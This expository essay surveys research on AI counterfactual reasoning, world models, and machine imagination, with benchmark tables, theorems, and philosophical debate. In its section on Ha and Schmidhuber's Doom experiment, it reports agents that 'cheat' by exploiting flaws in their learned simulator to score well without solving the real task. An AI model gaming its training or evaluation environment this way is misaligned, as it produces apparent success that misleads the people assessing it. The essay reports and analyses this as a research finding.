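Most what-if questions don't come with equations for working out the answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses 220 such questions from sites like *xkcd What If* and AlternateHistory, including "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?". Six models answered every question in free text. Because the questions have no single right answer, the researchers scored the explanations. GPT-5.4 broke each answer into claims and the causal links between them, then judged whether the text supported each link. It also scored the answer against a list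 of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of these two scores.

| Model | Causal links supported | Requirements met | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
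| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

All six models supported their causal links better on scientific and technical questions than on historical and social ones. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 72.8 and 57.4. We would expect this, since physics constrains what happens next much more tightly than history does.

The researchers also examined the errors in answers that scored below 60. GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise in 14.5% of its weak answers, and the other models did so in 30 to 39% of theirs. Earlier studies had found that models often revert to the facts when a premise contradicts their stored knowledge, so GPT-5.5, the best model, seems to have largely overcome this problem. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common, appearing in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60 to 70% of the others'.

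The first part of the score measures whether an answer spells out its causal links, not whether they are true, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that the model was right about 65% of the time. A historian who wrote that mobile internet would have spread more slowly without smartphones might also lose marks for leaving out the obvious steps in between. The study gives no scores for people, so we can't tell how an expert would do. Wang and colleagues checked the automatic scores against human judges and found a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the judges themselves.

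The test also can't fully separate memory from modelling, because people had already discussed many of the questions online. A better test of whether an AI has its own causal model would use a system that is new to it. *Unsatz* used new simulated systems, and where GPT-6 Astra solved them, it had formed a causal model that it could not have learned from any text.

### What a capable agent must have learned

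Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't succeed without a model of its environment. Anyone who can observe how a successful agent would act for various goals can recover the probability that an action in one situation leads to another situation.

Suppose a robot sometimes fails to open a stiff door. We give it a choice of two goals: press a red button and then open the door on at most k of 100 tries, or press a green button and then open it on more than k. The robot has to decide which outcome is more likely before it starts. It should press green when k is low and red when k is high. If it switches at about 70, its behaviour implies that the door opens about 70% of the time.

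If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one, so an agent with δ = 0.5 is at least half as likely as the best possible agent to reach each goal. For a door that opens half the time, an agent with n = 201 and δ = 0.5 gives an estimate within about 7 percentage points of the true probability. An agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model.

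The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, that every state is reachable from every other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. The result doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step, because Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

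The reasoning is close to interpretationism. If we know that a woman wants to see the Spanish parliament, the train she takes shows where she believes it is. The theorem recovers the true probabilities only because it assumes that the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent instead acts well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. An interpretationist could call the recovered model the agent's beliefs about its environment.

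A representationalist would want evidence that the agent has an inner model it uses for planning. The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows. A table listing the best action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. Like Block's conversation machine, it would behave as if it understood its world without working anything out. The experiments on Othello-GPT give better evidence of an inner model, because changing the network's representation of the board changed its moves.

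*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a related theorem about agents that keep making good decisions after their environment changes. An agent that can do this across a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which becomes exact as the agent's decisions become perfect. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge the patients' risks without a period of trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

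The assumptions are also demanding here. The agent must perform well under interventions on every relevant variable, though it may know which intervention has taken place. It makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the environment, and the best decision must depend on how the environment works. Even then, the theorem guarantees only the causal knowledge needed for the middle rung of Pearl's ladder, which concerns interventions. An agent could predict the effect of every intervention on students in general and still not know whether a particular student would have scored 65 or 35.

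No one has shown that a language model meets the conditions of either theorem outside a narrow domain. The theorems make it more plausible that an agent that reliably completes long and varied tasks has learned how its surroundings work. They don't support the same conclusion about a chatbot that answers what-if questions well, since it may never have to act on its answers.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

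A system that reasons about what would have happened also needs some sense of what could happen. Barcelona is not the capital of Spain, but it could have been. Spain's capital could not have been on the Sun, and "The capital of Spain is yesterday" doesn't describe anything.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such distinctions in models' activations. Their four categories were probable (e.g. chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they took many pairs of sentences that differed only in category, subtracted one sentence's activations at the full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then tested whether these directions could sort sentences from other datasets.

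In models with at least two billion weights, the directions did at least as well as the probability the model gave to the sentence. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The distinctions appeared in a fixed order during training, with nonsense separated from everything else early and the improbable separated from the impossible last. Young children also find it hard to tell the improbable from the impossible.

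The directions also reflected people's disagreements about which events are possible. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and compared these predictions with ones based on sentence probability. The table shows three examples for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| "Someone is about to stay awake for…" | People who said "possible" | Predicted from inner directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
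|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

So the models contain information about possibility that their word probabilities don't reveal, but it is less clear whether they use it. When the researchers pushed Gemma 2 2B towards the impossible, it completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with phrases such as "broken mirror" and "3D printer". When they pushed it towards the inconceivable, it suggested "smile". But a 3D printer could help to fix a car, and Llama 3.2 3B still wrote about people hitting balls with bats when pushed towards the inconceivable. The researchers measured the effect by checking how low a probability the unaltered model gave the new words. This can show that the words became less likely, but not that they became impossible.

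*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B handles logical impossibility. The model had to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising an open conceptual question). The statements included "This sentence is false" and a description of a plane figure that is both a square and a circle. The model labeled 55% of the statements correctly. It called 58 of them paradoxical, including half of the contradictions and eight of the 17 coherent statements.

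A probe did better at separating coherent statements from the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 79% in the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers given only the statements' length or wording scored at most 54%. The model seems to detect that something is wrong with a statement more reliably than it identifies what is wrong. However, Lee had written all the coherent statements as controls, so the probe may have picked up some other feature they shared.

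Lee argues that a signal like this should count as a concept only if it works under new systems of rules, holds up across subjects and models, and plays a part in the model's judgements. The first condition matters most for counterfactuals, because what is possible depends on what we suppose. In a story where fire absorbs heat, chilling a drink with fire is possible, but chilling it with yesterday still makes no sense. Lee suggests testing this with invented worlds whose rules are given in the prompt. If a model's activations for chilling with fire shifted from impossible to possible in such a world, while those for chilling with yesterday stayed the same, they would be tracking more than which phrases are odd in ordinary text. Researchers could then reverse that shift by steering and see whether a character in the story still used fire to cool a drink.

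## Imagined scenes and simulated futures

A person can judge that fire wouldn't chill a drink without picturing the flames or working out what they would do to the glass. Imagining usually involves more than such a judgement, and the word covers several activities. A woman who knows Madrid can picture its main square. She can simulate taking a later train and realise that she would miss a meeting. She can also invent a capital with canals for streets. Each activity can happen without the others. She may simulate the later train journey without picturing anything, and she invents nothing when she remembers the square. A machine could likewise be good at one of these activities and bad at another.

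### A separate attitude or a use of other attitudes

Most philosophers hold that imagining is an attitude in its own right, like the one Nichols and Stich assigned to their Possible World Box. On this view, someone could know everything a person believes, wants and intends, and how she reasons with all of it, without knowing whether she was imagining anything.

Langland-Hassan (2021), in *Book Symposium*, rejects this. A recipe for a cake can't list cake as an ingredient, and Langland-Hassan thinks an explanation of imagination likewise has to build it from other things, namely beliefs, desires, judgements, decisions and intentions. Imagination here means "rich, elaborated thought about the unreal, fantastical, fictional, or possible" that, unlike a delusion, doesn't tend to leave the thinker worse informed. It can include mental images but doesn't have to.

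On this view, someone who imagines Barcelona as the capital of Spain might be judging what would be different if it were, which doesn't amount to believing that it is. Langland-Hassan compares this to suspicion. To suspect that it will rain may be just to believe that rain is fairly likely, which is a belief with a different content. Chasid, in *Commentary by Alon Chasid on Explaining Imagination (with reply)*, still finds the thesis hard to accept at first sight, since people can ordinarily tell straight away whether they are imagining something or believing it. Another drawback is that, without a separate attitude, Langland-Hassan needs different recipes for pretending, following a story and reasoning about possibilities, while a rival can give one explanation for all of them.

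The disagreement affects what to look for in a machine. If imagining is a separate attitude, a machine needs a kind of state beyond its functional beliefs and desires to imagine. If Langland-Hassan is right, it only has to use those beliefs and desires in suitable ways.

Philosophers also disagree about whether imagining can teach anyone about the world. People can imagine almost anything they want, which makes imagination a doubtful source of information. Kind (2016), in *Imagining Under Constraints*, answers that people can choose to limit their imagining to what they know. In Kind's essay *Imagination*, someone picking a container for leftovers imagines the actual amount of food and so learns which container will do. A shopper who imagines plenty of milk in the fridge goes wrong because she left out the fact that her spouse finished it that morning.

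Kinberg and Levy argue in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited* that neither the reliability of imagination nor the constraints on it show that it produces knowledge of everyday facts. One reason for doubt is that the knowledge may come entirely from the constraints. But a person who knows the amount of food left and the size of each container must still combine these facts, and imagining is one way to do that. The reliability of imagination is hard to measure in people but much easier to measure in a machine, because researchers can record each prediction and compare it with what happens.

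### Planning in a learned world

An agent that plans with a learned world model imagines under constraints of this kind. The model is a network that has learned from experience how actions change a situation. Before acting, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It encodes the present, turning its latest observations into a state, which is a list of numbers.
2. It rolls possible actions forward. For each one, the model predicts the next state, then the state after that. Such a simulated sequence is called a rollout.
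3. It scores the outcomes, adding up the rewards the model predicts along the way and an estimate of what could still follow.
4. It takes the first action of the best sequence, observes what really happens, and starts again.

Suppose a cleaning robot with a low battery can either sweep or recharge. It earns points for sweeping and looks two steps ahead, so it compares four sequences of actions.

| First action | Second action | Points in step 1 | Points in step 2 | Points expected later | Total |
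|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Sweep | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Sweep | Recharge | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Recharge | Sweep | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Recharge | Recharge | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Sweeping twice would leave the robot stranded with a flat battery. If it swept once and then headed for the charger, it would probably run out on the way, so the model predicts only 2 points after the first step. The best sequence is to recharge and then sweep, so the robot recharges, even though sweeping would earn 3 points more in the first step. It then reads its battery again. If the charger is broken, the real reading replaces the predicted one and the robot makes a new plan.

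### Practising in a dream

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a world model instead of using the model to plan each move. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. From 10,000 rounds of random play, one network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A small controller then practised entirely inside these predictions, which Ha and Schmidhuber call a dream. In the real game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 needed to solve the task.

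Some controllers learned to cheat by moving in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. These tricks didn't work in the real game. The researchers made cheating harder by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the predictions are. The table shows the average number of steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | In the dream | In the real game |
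|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired. A controller that practised at this setting did slightly worse in the real game than one that moved at random, which survived for 210 steps. Like the shopper, it had relied on an imagined situation that was more convenient than the real one.

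*World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title, calls this use of simulation background planning. The agent stores the results of many imagined attempts in its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, and can then act quickly without simulating anything.

DeepMind's MuZero, by contrast, simulates before every move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, didn't tell it how the pieces move or how a position changes after a move. It learned three functions:

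s₀ = h(observations), (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ), (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

In MuZero, h encodes the present as a state s₀, and g takes a state and a hypothetical action a and predicts the reward r and the next state. From any state, f estimates which moves are promising (p) and how well things will turn out (v). With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five, so MuZero doesn't try them all. In board games it runs 800 simulations per move, mostly of the sequences that look best so far.

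MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that had been given the rules. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, it trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, yet with ten seconds per move it still did as well as a search that used the real rules. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

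### Minecraft diamonds and playable worlds

Dreamer, a series of agents that practise in imagination, has applied this approach to a much richer environment, the video game Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player must gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first program to learn to find diamonds from scratch, without human data or a designed sequence of lessons.

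Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without playing the game itself (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions, then practised on imagined continuations of the recordings. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning from recordings alone, though it did so in only 0.7% of the 1,000 new worlds where the researchers tested it for an hour each. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of the worlds. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, which copied the players without practising in imagination, made one in 11%.

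The design also guards against overoptimistic predictions. The part of the network that predicts the game receives the agent's actions but not its current task, so the task of finding a diamond can't directly make one more likely to appear in a prediction. The researchers also trained this part on a general sample of the recordings, because a sample full of successes would have made it predict success too often.

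A person tested the world models themselves by trying 16 tasks inside each, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and five in the best rival, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

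Google's Genie models generate worlds in many settings instead of simulating one game. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) reports that the series can generate scenes that last for minutes and that users can move through at up to 24 frames per second. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest version on 27 October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that only selected testers can use it so far.

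Such models still have difficulty with memory. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) tested agents that returned to rooms they had visited and had to predict what was in them. Two kinds of model could use what they had seen earlier as long as they received real frames, but they lost almost all of this ability once they had to continue from their own predicted frames.

### Imagining or calculating

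A rollout can be both a calculation and an act of imagining. It seems reasonable to call it imagining if it is about things that aren't present, the agent keeps it separate from what it perceives, and later observations can correct it. A spreadsheet that projects a mortgage balance for 2035 doesn't qualify. It is about a future debt only because its user reads the cells that way, and it never checks the projection against the bank's figure.

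Dreamer 4's rollouts are fairly clearly about absent things, because researchers can turn them into video of a particular player chopping a particular tree. This is less clear for MuZero, whose states only have to support good predictions about rewards, moves and results, and don't have to match the position on the board. They might represent how promising a position is without representing where the pieces are. Researchers could use probes to test whether the states encode the pieces' locations, as they did with Othello-GPT.

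Several designs keep imagining separate from perceiving. *DreamTest* (2026) says that the kind of world model used in earlier Dreamer agents has one process that infers the current state from observations and another that learns to predict it without the latest observation. Only the second supplies new states during imagination. The separation is much weaker in Ha and Schmidhuber's system. Their controller received the same kinds of numbers in the dream as in the game, with nothing to mark them as imagined. If someone had fed it dream states during a real game, it would have dodged fireballs that weren't there. A child who pretends to spill tea knows that the table is dry, but in this system only the surrounding program kept the dream separate from the game.

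An agent can correct either its plan or its world model. The cleaning robot corrects its plan whenever it reads its battery, and MuZero learns by comparing its predictions with the results of real games. Dreamer 4's world model learned from real recordings, but the researchers froze it while the agent practised, so practice could not have corrected a mistaken belief about lava, for example. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robotics system that feeds the agent's new experience back into the world model. This helps because a fixed model fails most often in situations that the agent reaches only after its behaviour has changed.

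A generated video doesn't meet these conditions by itself. Suppose a user asks a video model for a clip of a boat crossing a lake. The clip shows something absent, as a painting does. But the model isn't perceiving a lake that it must distinguish from the clip, and no later observation could prove the clip wrong, because it doesn't predict what any particular boat will do. Training on real videos did correct the model's general expectations, which may explain why the boat in the clip floats.

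An interactive world comes closer. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) requires a simulator to accept an action at any moment, update the state of the world and return a new observation. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) adds that the consequences must last, so a door that the user opens should still be open when she comes back. But a person exploring a world in Genie 4 uses it much as a reader uses a novel, and she may be the one doing the imagining. An agent could also consult such a world before it acts, as *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) recommends. If the agent started the simulation from its real surroundings and compared the prediction with what actually happened, the agent and the world model together would meet all three conditions.

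### An umbrella made of letters

Language models usually have no separate world model to run, but researchers can test them on tasks that people solve by forming images. In one such task, a person imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left, and attaches a capital J to the middle of its lower edge. The result looks like an umbrella.

*Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) used 60 problems of this kind. Twelve came from a 1989 study by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah, and the other 48 were new, so the models could not have memorised them. A hundred people each heard 15 of the problems read aloud and answered without drawing anything, while the models received the instructions as text. Other people and the researchers then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer described the correct picture.

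People scored 2.85 on average, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.13, GPT-5 scored 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.65. The leads of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro over people pass the strict statistical threshold that McCarty and Morales set for their many comparisons, but o3's does not. Older and cheaper models mostly did much worse than people. Half of each score came from ratings by the researchers, who knew the intended answers, so the exact figures depend partly on their judgement. People answered "I don't know" 54 times, and the models never did.

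GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 3.35 with the most reasoning. Letting o3 generate a picture at each step lowered its score to 2.77. These results suggest that the models reached their answers through words, although the pictures may have failed to help because image generators were bad at combining shapes.

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether mental images are more like pictures or descriptions. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object, and found that they took longer the greater the angle between the drawings. Stephen Kosslyn and others concluded that people rotate something like a picture in their minds. Zenon Pylyshyn replied that people may be reasoning with descriptions, and take longer because they know that real objects take longer to turn through larger angles. The letter task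 seemed to favour pictures, because people find the umbrella by combining the shapes of "D" and "J", and the letters' names don't suggest one.

The models' success weakens that argument, since it suggests that a system can do the task by manipulating descriptions, though it doesn't show that people do it that way. McCarty and Morales also can't rule out picture-like states inside the models, because the makers of the leading ones don't disclose enough about their design. The task may mainly require spatial imagery, which represents where things are, rather than object imagery, which represents what they look like. Language models can learn about spatial relations from text, and some people with brain damage have lost conscious images but can still reason about space.

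People with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, provide similar evidence. They make up between 1% and 4% of the population, do almost as well as others on most imagery tasks, and often say that they use words. One person in McCarty and Morales's sample reported no imagery at all and came fifth out of 100. Of the seven who reported the most vivid imagery, four scored well below the median. One person's score is weak evidence, and people with aphantasia might have images that they aren't conscious of. But vivid imagery doesn't seem to be what makes someone good at the task, so a machine's lack of it would be a poor reason to say that the machine can't imagine in this sense.

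### Hume's faculty in a network

Buckner, in *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, argues that deep learning systems can have part of the faculty that David Hume called imagination. Jerry Fodor had listed four things that rational thought requires and that he believed Hume's theory of learning by association could not explain:

- producing an example of an abstract category, such as a particular triangle to reason about;
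- combining ideas into new ones, such as a unicorn;
- deciding what to do in a new situation by simulating it;
- telling causal relations between thoughts from relations of meaning.

Hume assigned all these tasks to the imagination but couldn't say how it worked, which Fodor regarded as cheating. Buckner replies that networks can now do some of them. An image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, such as the face of a person who doesn't exist. Changing the numbers in one direction may rotate the face, and adding lists together can combine features from different pictures. Buckner's example of simulation is Imagination-Augmented Agents, a 2017 DeepMind system, but MuZero and Dreamer are stronger examples. Buckner says little about how a network would tell causal relations from relations of meaning.

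*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) objects that producing a picture of a bell from the idea of a bell doesn't explain why the sound of a bell makes someone think of food, which was what Fodor wanted to know. It also cites tests in which image generators failed to combine ideas correctly. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew scenes such as a monkey touching an iguana, people judged that the pictures matched the descriptions only 22% of the time. Those tests used models from 2022 to 2024. The best language models in the umbrella task could combine shapes correctly through up to four steps, though in words instead of pictures. The point about association doesn't depend on which models are current, but it concerns only one of the jobs Hume gave the imagination.

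Another objection is that these systems lack a purpose. *The Role of Value in Creative Imagining* (2026) describes the imagining behind inventions as voluntary and connected to feelings and motives. An image generator that draws a radish in a tutu has no use for the picture and would draw anything else as readily. The objection seems right about image generators, but it applies much less to planning agents. The cleaning robot simulates recharging because of the points it could earn afterwards, so its rollouts have a purpose in a functional sense, even though its designers chose the points. Inventing also requires deciding which ideas to keep. The materials agent did something like this when it dropped its Jahn–Teller hypothesis after running simulations, though it judged the hypothesis by whether it was true, not by whether it was beautiful or useful.

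Others object that machines have no experience. If this means consciousness, the evidence from aphantasia doesn't answer the objection, since people with aphantasia are conscious even though they lack mental images. Someone who thinks that imagining must feel like something can accept all these results and still deny that any machine imagines, just as they could deny that it believes. If experience means contact with the world, however, machines differ from one another. Hume thought that imagination rearranges what a person has already perceived. Dreamer 4 had only people's recordings to rearrange, whereas the previous version had experience from its own actions, such as digging tunnels.
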